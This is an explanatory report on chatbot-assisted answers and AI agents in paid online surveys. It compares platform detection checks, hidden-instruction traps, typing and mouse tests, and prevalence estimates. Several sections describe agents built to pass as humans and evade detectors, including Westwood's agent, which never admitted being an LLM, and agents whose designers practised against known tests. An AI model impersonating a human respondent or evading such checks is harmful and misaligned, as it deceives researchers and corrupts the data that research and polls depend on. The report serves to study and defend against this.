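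Prolific tells participants in *What are authenticity checks?* that the checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions, and its *Methodological justification pack* puts the detection rate at about four in five AI-assisted responses. If 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, as Sehgal and colleagues estimated, the checks would flag about 80 AI-assisted submissions and 59 genuine ones out of every 10,000. Prolific also advertises a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of flags are correct, but that figure probably comes from a test in which AI answers were far more common.

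In *Should I Reject This Participant?*, Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain that on Connect, too, rejected participants lose their pay and their approval rating falls. But researchers there can choose to pay participants they reject. Connect limits rejections to 20% of participants unless the researcher contacts support. CloudResearch's *Manage Participants* recommends rejecting low-quality participants even when an ethics board requires payment, so that the company learns about them. Prolific, by contrast, wants researchers to protect a participant's record unless the evidence is clear. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's complicated rules probably lead researchers to report less chatbot use than they find.

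University ethics offices may further restrict when researchers can refuse payment. Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) tells researchers to follow any payment conditions in their consent forms, and warns that without such conditions they may have to pay everyone. Researchers therefore need to decide before the study opens how to treat AI-assisted answers.

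### Prolific's guarantee

Since 31 March 2026, Prolific has compensated researchers for some AI agents that get into their studies. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers receive Prolific credits worth double the cost, including Prolific's fee and any VAT, of each submission that the bot check rates Low. The study must run on Qualtrics with bot checks switched on, and researchers in Brazil, Italy and Spain are not eligible. Prolific can end the offer at any time under its *100% Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*.

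Prolific guarantees researchers "twice your money back" for any agent that its pre-study checks miss, but it pays only if its own check during the study catches the agent. The guarantee also excludes people who paste from a chatbot, although Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, called them a far more common threat than agents. Researchers can report participants whom the checks didn't flag, but they receive no credits for those participants.

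Researchers get the credits whether they approve or reject a flagged submission. Rejecting it presumably also saves them the participant's reward, so they have a financial reason to reject it when in doubt.

### Nine versions of one task

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports the most informative test of requests and obstacles, a 720-person experiment run on Prolific on 23 July 2023. The experiment randomly assigned workers to nine versions of the medical summary task, with about 80 people in each.

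The versions combined three kinds of instruction with three kinds of page. Workers saw no instruction about AI, an indirect request for "the best human generated responses possible" in their own words, or a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring them. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image to stop workers copying the words, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimate of LLM use in each version.

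| Request | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle lowered estimated LLM use from 27.6% to about 16%, a drop of roughly two fifths that the researchers describe as almost half. Averaged across the table, the image lowered LLM use by about 8 percentage points, the paste block by 7, the direct request by 6 and the indirect request by 2. All but the last effect were statistically significant. The individual estimates in the table are less certain, and the true value for the 27.6% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 35%.

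The direct request may have made workers less honest about using ChatGPT. On the ordinary page, it lowered the classifier's estimate by less than 4 points, but the share of workers who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Workers who received the request had just read a warning about monitoring, so some of them probably used ChatGPT and then denied it, even though the follow-up questionnaire promised that admitting it would not affect their pay. But when the page blocked pasting, the share who admitted AI use was higher with a direct request (9.1%) than with no request (4.9%).

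Prolific's advice to researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, does not describe this experiment very accurately. It credits "explicit, reasoned instructions" with reducing AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%, but the instruction in the experiment gave no reason for the ban. Those figures come from the experiment's strictest measure, which counts only implausibly fast work and pasted traces of ChatGPT's interface, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Prolific's wording also suggests that combining the image with the paste block nearly halved LLM use, but the experiment never combined them. The lowest estimates came from pairing one of these obstacles with a direct request.

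Presenting instructions as an image is probably a weaker obstacle today, because ChatGPT has been able to read images since September 2023, two months after the experiment. Prolific still suggests presenting them as a screenshot.

### A promise and a threat

Xu and Malkin tested a more polite request in their drone survey on Prolific. Before the questions began, 50 participants read that the researchers needed "real opinions of real people" and had to either agree to work without AI or state that they couldn't guarantee it. The detection method flagged nobody in this group, compared with four (8%) of the 50 participants who saw no request.

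The difference was not statistically significant (p = .970). Xu and Malkin adjusted that p-value for the many comparisons in their study, which makes the result look weaker than it is. Without the adjustment, four out of 50 against none out of 50 gives a p-value of about .12, which is still weak evidence. A longer version of the survey, which made no request, had only one flagged participant out of 50. The request may have worked, or the shorter survey may have drawn a few more chatbot users by chance.

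Xu and Malkin still recommend asking participants not to use AI, since a request takes almost no effort and participants then can't claim the rules were unclear. A request can also keep out some AI agents, which refuse to complete surveys that forbid AI.

CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, describes an experiment in which three groups on Connect answered the same open-ended questions. One group received no instruction about AI, another was asked not to use it, and the third was told that AI-assisted work would be rejected. The request reduced AI use "somewhat", and only one person in 100 used AI under the threat. CloudResearch gives no figures for the other two groups, so the size of the effect is unknown. It detected AI use with an AI-text detector and its own screening tool, and it acknowledges that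 neither is foolproof. People facing a threat also have more reason to hide their AI use, which would make the threat look more effective than it was.

### Less AI without better data

Xu and Malkin found that almost everyone in an unrestricted group on MTurk appeared to use a chatbot. They blocked copying and pasting for a separate group of 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% of them still used an LLM. One participant in the restricted group answered a question about a dinner guest with 72 words on Ada Lovelace and her "poetic curiosity". Keystroke records were missing for 13.7% of this group, which suggests that some people had disabled the code that enforced the block.

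A further problem was that 29.4% of the participants who could not paste gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Some of them might have pasted a chatbot's answer if they had been able to. Without a count of low-quality answers in the unrestricted group, it is impossible to tell how many the block caused. The 27.5% is also not comparable with the 83.7% that Xu and Malkin found in the unrestricted group, because their main detection rule depends on paste records, which the block eliminated.

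A technical barrier removes the easiest way to cheat, but it can leave the researcher with more undetected AI answers than before. Suppose 20 of 100 participants would paste in chatbot answers. If the page allows pasting and records it, the researcher might catch 18 of them and miss two. If the page blocks pasting, perhaps 12 of the 20 give up on the chatbot, while the other eight get round the block and leave no paste record. AI use has fallen from 20 people to eight, but undetected AI answers have risen from two to eight. The 12 who gave up may also have typed careless answers, because the barrier doesn't make a bored participant more interested in the survey.

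This is why Xu and Malkin advise researchers to keep pasting enabled and record it, although they suspect that blocking it would work better outside MTurk. Prolific suggests disabling pasting, but its LLM check uses pasting as a sign of chatbot use, so a researcher who blocks pasting and also runs the check removes some of the evidence it uses.

Requests can also affect people who comply. In the nine-version experiment, workers who saw the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, according to the published version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The loss was similar among summaries that the classifier labelled human. The researchers suspect that the request made workers reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, perhaps because copied wording might look suspicious. Someone who only wants good summaries might be better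 off without the request, but the loss is easier to justify in a study of how people summarise.

### What researchers do in practice

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 44 who had noticed LLM answers in their own studies, 41 had expected them, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Warnings were the most common precaution (21 researchers), followed by attention checks (19), blocks on pasting (10) and CAPTCHAs (6). Of the ten who expected LLM answers but took no precautions, five were unsure what to do.

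Attention checks and CAPTCHAs are surprisingly popular, given that they do little to stop a person using a chatbot. As Prolific points out, someone can solve a CAPTCHA and then ask ChatGPT for the answers. The survey can't show how well any precaution works, because these figures include only researchers who had noticed LLM answers and leave out any whose precautions prevented the problem entirely.

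After finding LLM answers, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately and 6 kept them without special treatment. Researchers could choose more than one option. Seventeen rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and 7 withheld payment, while 13 took no action against anyone. Only five of the 44 had used an automated detector, so at least 12 of those who rejected work must have relied on other evidence, such as writing style or speed. Prolific's current rules would not allow researchers to reject an answer merely because it sounded like ChatGPT.

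A fairer way to handle doubtful answers, recommended by both Prolific and the paper reporting the survey, is to run the analysis with and without them and report both results. If both versions lead to the same conclusion, nobody has to decide whether a particular participant cheated. Prolific adds that researchers should set the rule for excluding answers before anyone sees the data, because otherwise they can discard whatever spoils the result.

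Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey. Its instructions had not told them not to.

### Recordings, locked browsers and supervision

Researchers who need stronger assurance can watch participants work. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort and would like platforms to offer the locked-down browsers that some universities use to block other programs and websites during online exams. Janet Xu told Stanford Graduate School of Business that one popular type of survey software can ask for a voice recording instead of written text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* advises researchers to consider laboratory studies or supervised online sessions when unaided answers are crucial. One researcher who took its survey prefers a small in-house group with random checks on the answers. None of the experiments above tested these measures,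 so their effect on AI use is unknown.

Supervising participants can cost more than paying them. A ten-minute survey of 500 people costs $750 in rewards at $1.50 each. Supervising them one at a time would take 83 hours, or about $1,700 at $20 an hour, not counting time lost to scheduling and missed appointments. Screen recordings are cheaper if someone watches only a sample, but they can capture private messages and other personal information that the researcher then has to protect. A locked-down browser may shut out people who rely on translation or accessibility software, or who use a computer they don't control.

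These measures also affect who takes part, which can distort the results more than chatbots would. Suppose 30% of the public strongly objects to being filmed by delivery drones, and half of those people refuse to take a survey that records their screen. If everyone else agrees to take it, only 18% of respondents will strongly object. Without the recording, the result would be about 28%, even if 8% of the answers came from a chatbot that never strongly objects.

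Direct observation makes more sense when it can answer the researcher's question. Lookit's *Preventing spam*, guidance from a platform for online studies with children, argues that researchers should catch every adult who takes part but has no child at all. Video suits that purpose because it shows whether a child is present. It is less useful for identifying who wrote an answer, since a webcam may not show what is on the participant's screen.

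For an ordinary opinion survey on a vetted panel, where chatbot use is probably below 10%, clearly asking participants not to use chatbots and recording when they paste text is better than surveillance. Supervision is easier to justify for a small study that depends on unaided writing, especially if the task is long and tedious.

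## Agents that complete whole tasks and the tests that detect them

An AI agent can complete a survey without anyone pasting text or switching tabs, so some of the signs that expose a person using a chatbot may be missing. But an agent operates the page differently from a person, which can reveal it. Researchers can run agents themselves and know exactly which responses came from one, so detection is easier to measure for agents than for chatbot answers. These measurements cover only the agents the researchers chose to run.

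### How an agent fills in a survey

Most agents work in a loop of observing, planning and acting. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built one for surveys in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*. An agent like theirs might face a question about closing a shopping street to cars, with five options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose".

1. The agent's software collects the page's text and underlying code, which lists every box, button and option. It may also take a screenshot.
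2. From the code, the software works out which actions are possible. Here the agent can select one of the five options and click "Next".
3. The software sends this information to an LLM, along with instructions about the job. The LLM returns an answer and the action that enters it, such as selecting "strongly oppose".
4. A browser-control tool carries out the action, and the software reads the page again. If the action failed, the LLM plans another.

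The third step is what a scripted bot lacks.

A typical attention check, such as an instruction to select "somewhat agree", catches people who skim. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that such checks worked well when human error was the main concern. But an LLM processes the whole question every time and is trained to follow written instructions. Panda and colleagues ran 600 surveys in about three hours using three small, freely available models on a single computer, and the models passed the attention checks in every completed run.

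In one of those checks, participants had to choose between two pictures. These models could not see the pictures, so they used the descriptions and file names in the page's code. When the researchers replaced these with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. A model that could process screenshots still did well. Removing the descriptions also disadvantages blind participants, whose screen readers depend on them.

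### Westwood's synthetic respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), is the best-known demonstration. It describes an agent that Westwood built and ran mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each run began with a persona, including an age, education, income and home state, and the agent kept a record of its earlier answers. For example, an 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the children had grown up.

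Westwood had an AI agent answer 20 attention checks as each of 300 personas. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. On another question, humans were supposed to type 17 and LLMs were supposed to type the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

The 99.8% pass rate is based only on the agent's answers. To save time, Westwood generated them directly from the LLM, without the part of the agent that operates a survey page in a humanlike way. He demonstrated the complete process separately, but the pass rate doesn't show how often a test of typing or mouse movement would have caught the agent. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* was therefore too broad in reporting that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time".

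Westwood put the cost of using the model at about five cents per survey, against a typical reward of $1.50. That figure doesn't include what a fraudster would spend to build the agent and obtain accounts that get past a panel's identity checks.

Westwood then calculated how many false responses would have changed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 per poll would have put the trailing candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put that candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the other candidate reverse it. Seventeen bribed humans would have the same effect, but agents could make such responses much cheaper. An attacker would still have to get the agents into the panel and then the sample,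 and Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune.

Agents could also distort experiments without anyone intending it. Westwood repeated a study of whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. His agent guessed the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its support for a strike was 34 percentage points higher when the target was a non-democracy, compared with about 10 points in an earlier study of people. Agents like this one would exaggerate a real effect, which careless participants usually make harder to see. Guessing the hypothesis may not have caused the larger difference, though, since the LLM might produce more stereotyped opinions than people do even when it can't infer the study's purpose.

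This evidence shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Westwood writes that he is not claiming synthetic respondents dominate online panels. Rothschild and colleagues still think his article overstates the danger and conflates distinct risks.

### Questions that people and models answer differently

A useful test question gets one answer from nearly all people and a different one from nearly all agents. One kind, the reverse shibboleth, asks for something that is easy for an LLM but beyond most people, such as writing a program in the old computer language FORTRAN. Most people will decline, while an agent may do it. But Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of such requests.

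Other questions include an instruction, in transparent text, to give a particular, unlikely answer. People looking at the screen can't see it, but an agent that reads the page's code may follow it. A screen reader might also read the instruction aloud to a blind participant, so giving that answer doesn't prove that a participant is an agent.

Visual tasks rely on differences between how people see and how models process images. These tasks often exclude too many people, but in a pilot of *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), a moving-image puzzle, 181 of 182 managers recruited through Prolific answered correctly. The puzzle is useful only while agents fail it. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026) reports that a laboratory that studies eating disorders also found differences between ChatGPT's agent and people on video tasks and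 online games.

Tests that depend on something models do badly are likely to lose value as models improve. Hidden instructions and reverse shibboleths avoid this problem because they exploit things a model does more readily than a person, but they can fail if the model recognises the trap.

### Browser, mouse and keyboard

A website can also check a browser's screen size, fonts, time zone and processor. Together these form a "browser fingerprint", which may reveal that a visitor is using a rented server rather than a home computer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared this evidence with behaviour on the page. They had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study, then trained a classifier to tell the agents from the students and from one another.

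The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. Browser fingerprints did worse because an agent running on someone's own computer may show that computer's ordinary settings. Three of the agents had identical fingerprints on the same machine. Even 0.82 may be too high, because the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones. In a real survey, a participant's agent could run on their usual laptop.

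The students paused for longer between keystrokes than the agents did, and their pauses varied much more. Some agents filled a text box all at once, and others typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys. The agents also scrolled in jumps. According to CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, a person's mouse cursor tends to curve, overshoot and correct itself, while an agent's path is usually straight or unnaturally smooth.

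General bot protection may miss these agents. The detection service of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, caught only one of the seven. Behavioural tests also have gaps, since a participant on a phone has no mouse to track.

### Two companies test their own detectors

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Prolific compared seven detection methods in a single survey. The company recruited 125 people with very high approval ratings from its own panel and ran five agents 25 times each. Four agents used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Prolific's engineers built the fifth to take surveys undetected.

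| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Three visual tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

The reCAPTCHA score is a risk rating that Google's software assigns without showing a puzzle. In the consistency checks, participants answered the same opinion question twice, worded differently each time. The visual tasks caught every agent but would have excluded nearly a third of the people. Only the agent that Prolific had built to avoid detection failed the attention checks at a significant rate.

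Mouse tracking did almost as well as Prolific's own check, and researchers can do it themselves. But Gordon warns that they would probably have to set new thresholds for each survey, because the number of mouse movements depends on the number of pages and questions.

Prolific sells access to its panel, and the winning check is one of its selling points. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes Gordon giving nearly the same result, with 124 people instead of 125. Westwood told the site that Prolific had a financial stake in the research and had not made the check available for outsiders to verify. Researchers who use the check see only its rating, not how that rating was produced.

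CloudResearch reported its own test in December 2025, with more than 500 survey completions by agents and more than 500 by people. The test used a market-research questionnaire about fire eaters, first written for a study with Kellogg's. The company combined measures of typing, navigation and timing in a statistical model that classified each respondent as human or AI. The model correctly classified every agent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of people. Attention checks barely distinguished agents from people, since 91.6% of agents and 88.4% of people passed all four.

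CloudResearch calls this a "randomized trial", but it describes no random assignment. It says its systems judged the responses without being given labels for which came from AI. More seriously, the company doesn't mention setting aside any responses to test the finished model. A model trained and scored on the same thousand responses will usually look more accurate than it is. CloudResearch also sells the detector, and nobody else can repeat the test because the company doesn't name the agents.

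Both companies found that behaviour on the page identifies agents far more reliably than attention checks do, and the *FP-Agent* results support this finding. The perfect scores are little help in judging which company's detector is better, because the two tests used different agents, people and surveys.

### A test with people in the room

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* provides the strongest validation so far. The university researchers had 211 people take the survey in person, so they knew that the responses were human. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that few people but many agents failed: a typing test, a reverse shibboleth in several parts, two hidden instructions and the reCAPTCHA score.

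Every run of three commercial agents given simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, as did five of the 211 people (2.4%). The typing test alone caught all of those agents and flagged none of the people in the room. With only five people flagged, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. It may be towards the upper end, because the researchers chose the five tests partly for their low failure rates among these same people.

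The reverse shibboleth was the second most effective test here, although similar questions performed poorly at Prolific. The wording and difficulty of such questions probably matter a lot, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a new one will work.

The researchers also asked outside experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents. Another designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, and the final version of that agent passed the first four tests every time. This designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking browsers' terms of use.

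That agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey for a reward of $1. Westwood got plausible answers for five cents, but getting past tests of behaviour as well cost more than a hundred times as much. The two surveys and models differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Nobody would run such an agent for the reward, but someone who wanted to change a poll's result might pay far more than $6 a response. The cost is likely to fall as models get cheaper.

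Agents were harder to catch when people worked with them. The tests flagged only 66.7% of runs in which a person helped OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, though the researchers say a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. Participants who use an agent for part of a survey may be harder for these tests to detect than those who leave the whole survey to it.

### Agents that refuse or identify themselves

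Some commercial agents won't take surveys at all. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran the Claude, Gemini and Perplexity browser agents on three versions of their drone survey. Each agent attempted each version 30 times, and the table shows how many of those attempts ended in a completed survey.

| Survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Participants asked not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
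| Pasting disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini refused all 90 times because the consent form indicated that the researchers wanted answers from people. Claude refused all 30 times when the researchers asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity completed that version of the survey seven times, but each time it selected the option stating that it could not guarantee an AI-free response. Perplexity entered text by pasting, so it failed when the researchers disabled pasting. Claude's text arrived without any paste or keyboard events, and the absence of these events is a sign of an agent.

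On the ordinary version, Claude and Perplexity each completed nine of ten runs when the prompt only gave them an opinion about technology. When the prompt told them to avoid detection, Claude completed only three and Perplexity two.

The survey also included a question about whether participants had used an LLM. The agents reported LLM use in 61 of the 63 completed surveys, though two of those answers named ChatGPT instead of the actual agent. Claude also sometimes identified itself in the optional comments box. None of the survey's human participants on Prolific had reported using AI.

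Researchers can't rely on agents to be this honest. Whether an agent refuses or admits what it is depends on how a company has trained its model and set up its product, which explains why three agents could respond so differently to the same page. An update could make either response more or less likely. Users can also write more elaborate instructions than Xu and Malkin did, and Westwood's agent never admitted to being an LLM when asked directly. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can avoid a commercial product's restrictions.

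Researchers tend to remove agents that admit to being AI, so any agents left in the data are the ones that lied. A survey in which nobody admits using AI could therefore still contain agents. Asking about AI use is still worthwhile, since it takes participants a few seconds and may catch a carelessly set up agent.

### Known agents and unknown ones

Prolific's perfect score covers 125 agent runs, but only five agents, and running the same agent 25 times mostly shows that it behaves consistently. A check that misses one in five kinds of agent would still catch all five kinds in a random sample about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a perfect result on five agents is weak evidence about a sixth. The results for humans are more informative because they come from 125 different people, but even zero false flags among them is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 3%.

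People who run agents for money find out when a platform closes their accounts, and they can stop using the agents that were caught. The agents still in use later will tend to be the ones the detector misses, so its detection rate can fall even if its false-positive rate stays the same.

Many of the signs are unintended results of how the software was written. Wang and colleagues traced two agents' typing patterns to particular settings in their code, which a developer could change in the next update for reasons unrelated to surveys. Claude changed how it entered text when the researchers' prompt asked it to type, though it still typed far too fast for a person. The researchers warn that later agents may behave more like humans.

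The *FP-Agent* score of 0.999 doesn't address this problem, because Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the other 20%, with the same seven agents in both. A harder test would train the classifier on six agents and check whether it recognises the seventh as non-human, or train it on this year's versions and test it on next year's. The six agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* whose designers knew nothing about the survey come closest to such a test. The result was encouraging, but it shows only what six designers could do in 2026.

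In the same experiment, the only expert's agent to get through came from the designer who knew the tests, which helps explain why companies keep their methods secret. CloudResearch refuses to publish the signals it looks for because doing so would be "a gift to the people building the bots". But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims. An independent team could get round this by testing a secret detector on responses whose origin only that team knows.

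### The Bot Olympics

CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* (2026) announced a $50,000 prize for anyone who could build an agent that gets past the company's detectors. A research team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) will judge the contest, which is supposed to run every three months. CloudResearch's Leib Litman explained that catching every bot in May doesn't stop somebody from building an undetectable one in June.

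*The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), a set of slides for an industry conference in July, sets out the rules of a contest between AI agents and detection tools. Attackers submit the agents, and detection companies submit the tools. Each agent completes surveys 500 times, alongside 500 real people. An MIT team gives every response an identification number, so neither the attackers nor the detection companies know which responses are human. The team scores each tool on its detection rate and false-positive rate, then publishes the results. The prize appears to go to an agent that gets past every tool in the contest.

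The first round was under way by June 2026, and CloudResearch expected results within weeks. Neither the company nor MIT appears to have published any by early December.

This design is better than a company testing its own detectors, but the human participants come from Connect, CloudResearch's own panel, which already supplies data for improving its detectors. CloudResearch's tools may therefore raise fewer false alarms in the contest than with people from elsewhere, which would give it an advantage over rival detection companies. Recruiting people from several panels would make the comparison fairer.

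CloudResearch also argues that an unclaimed prize would be strong evidence that undetectable agents don't yet exist. It compares the contest to the magician James Randi's $1 million prize for proof of paranormal powers, which nobody ever won. But a fraudster with an undetectable agent has a good reason not to enter, because entering would give the agent to the people trying to detect it. At Westwood's estimated profit of $1.45 per survey, the agent would earn $50,000 after about 34,500 surveys. An unclaimed prize also wouldn't show that every tool in the contest works, since an agent could fool all but one of them and still lose.

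## How many agents are at work on survey platforms

Agents can complete surveys, but to find out how many do, researchers have to give detection tests to ordinary paid respondents and work out how many of the failures came from agents. Two teams did this across several platforms in 2026. One found that 6% to 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, while the other flagged 1% or fewer on almost every platform.

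### The two studies

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the university study with the higher figures, put one survey on seven platforms and collected 893 responses. Anyone who failed at least one of the five validated tests (typing, obscure knowledge, two hidden instructions and reCAPTCHA) counted as possible AI. The failure rate was lowest on Prolific (6%) and highest on MTurk (41%). Among the 211 people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%.

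Prolific funded the other study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, and one of its researchers, Andrew Gordon, led it. The team recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, in 13 groups of about 400. It relied mainly on Prolific's bot check, which looks for signs of an automated browser, and added six behavioural indicators. The team flagged 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. It judged that these responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of LLM-based agents.

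Both studies put MTurk far above everything else. The rankings below it are much less certain, because the university study had as few as 76 respondents on one platform. Nine of those 76 failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6% to 21%. Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the rates on the next three platforms, or from the 2.4% among people tested in person.

### Correcting for the tests' mistakes

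Neither study's raw figures are estimates of how many agents there are, because the flagged share includes humans whom a test wrongly flags and leaves out agents it misses. The correction for chatbot classifiers works here too:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The table applies it to the university study, using the 2.4% failure rate of people tested in person as the false-positive rate. One column shows the result if the five tests catch every agent, and the other shows it if they catch 80%. The 80% figure is illustrative but plausible, since the tests caught only two thirds of runs in which a person helped OpenAI's Atlas agent.

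| Platform | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any test | Estimated agents, perfect detection | Estimated agents, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
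| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| MTurk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 49.7% |

Changing the assumed detection rate moves the MTurk estimate by ten percentage points but the Prolific estimate by only one, because more people fail on MTurk. The false-positive rate matters more where few people fail. If 5% of honest people would fail when they take the survey at home, the Prolific estimate drops from 3.7% to about 1%, while the MTurk estimate only drops to 38%.

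A figure of 5% at home is plausible. In-person participants had little opportunity to look up answers or paste in text because research assistants supervised them. Participants at home can do both, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make some of them fail.

### What a failed test can mean

Each of the five tests detects a behaviour that agents often show, but some people show it too. Someone who looks up an obscure fact can fail the knowledge test. A participant who copies a question into ChatGPT may also copy the hidden instruction, and the chatbot may follow it. An inattentive person who clicks at random will sometimes choose the unlikely answer that a hidden instruction specifies. The correction removes such cases only to the extent that they also occurred among the people tested in person.

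AI-assisted answers are probably the largest complication. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of their MTurk participants and 8% of their Prolific participants for chatbot use, and saw no sign of a browser agent on either platform. They used a different flagging rule, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that a platform can have a very high rate of suspicious responses without any agents. The university researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who only use an LLM to improve their own answers.

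In validation, the typing test flagged nobody tested in person and caught every agent working alone, except one whose designer knew all the tests. On Prolific, only three of the 12 respondents who failed any test failed this one. If the typing test works as well on real platforms as it did in validation, the other nine were probably not agents working alone, and such agents made up at most 1.5% of the Prolific sample. That is close to what the Prolific-funded study found.

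The same reasoning barely lowers the MTurk figure, because 37 of the 41 participants who failed any test on MTurk failed the typing test. The reasoning also can't separate agents from people who paste, because the typing test flags some kinds of pasting. On Connect and the Qualtrics panel, at least half of those who failed any test failed the typing test, so the estimates for these two platforms remain less certain than Prolific's.

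The university researchers also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who had passed. On MTurk, removing respondents who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the ratings of people tested in person. The researchers offer this as evidence that undetected agents can change a survey's results. The suspicious responses did change the results of this survey, but some may have come from people using chatbots, who would also be expected to approve of the practice.

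*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, states that the study confirmed "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms". The data don't support a claim that strong. The study did not establish that Prolific had any agents, and on the other platforms it counted failed tests, some of which people could have failed.

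### What 1% means in the Prolific-funded study

A low flagged share also needs correcting for false positives. Prolific's bot check wrongly flagged none of the 124 people in its pilot, according to Retraction Watch. But if the true false-positive rate were 2.4%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false flags (0.976¹²⁴ ≈ 0.05), and under a stricter calculation the rate could be nearly 3%. A platform where the check flags 1% of responses may therefore have no agents.

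The main study puts a tighter upper limit on the check's false-positive rate than the pilot does. Outside MTurk, the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses. Most of those responses presumably came from people, so the rate can't be much above 1%.

The check could also be missing agents, but for agents to make up 5% of responses while it flags only 1%, it would have to miss at least four out of five. That seems unlikely for agents like the five Prolific tested, but it is harder to rule out for an agent whose designer has practised against the check.

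A false-positive rate of 1% can't explain MTurk's 11 to 16%. But that 1% was measured on people from other platforms, and MTurk has long had workers who connect through rented remote computers to hide their location. A check for automated environments might wrongly flag these workers as bots. Nobody outside Prolific can tell whether it does, because the company keeps its method secret.

Gordon blames scripted bots because the flagged responses scored low on consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas three AI chatbots that the team ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. This is reasonable evidence that the flagged responses didn't come from capable, well-configured agents, but it doesn't rule out cheap or badly built ones. Gordon reported that in Prolific's own pilot, the agent its engineers had built to avoid detection failed attention checks at a significant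 rate, so an LLM-based agent can look like a bad respondent.

The finding also fits poorly with earlier research that traced most bad MTurk data to people. Justin Sulik, who had argued against blaming bots for the bad data, co-wrote the Prolific-funded study. The earlier evidence ended in 2023, so scripted bots may have become more common since. Some of the flagged responses could also have come from people who used a script for part of the work.

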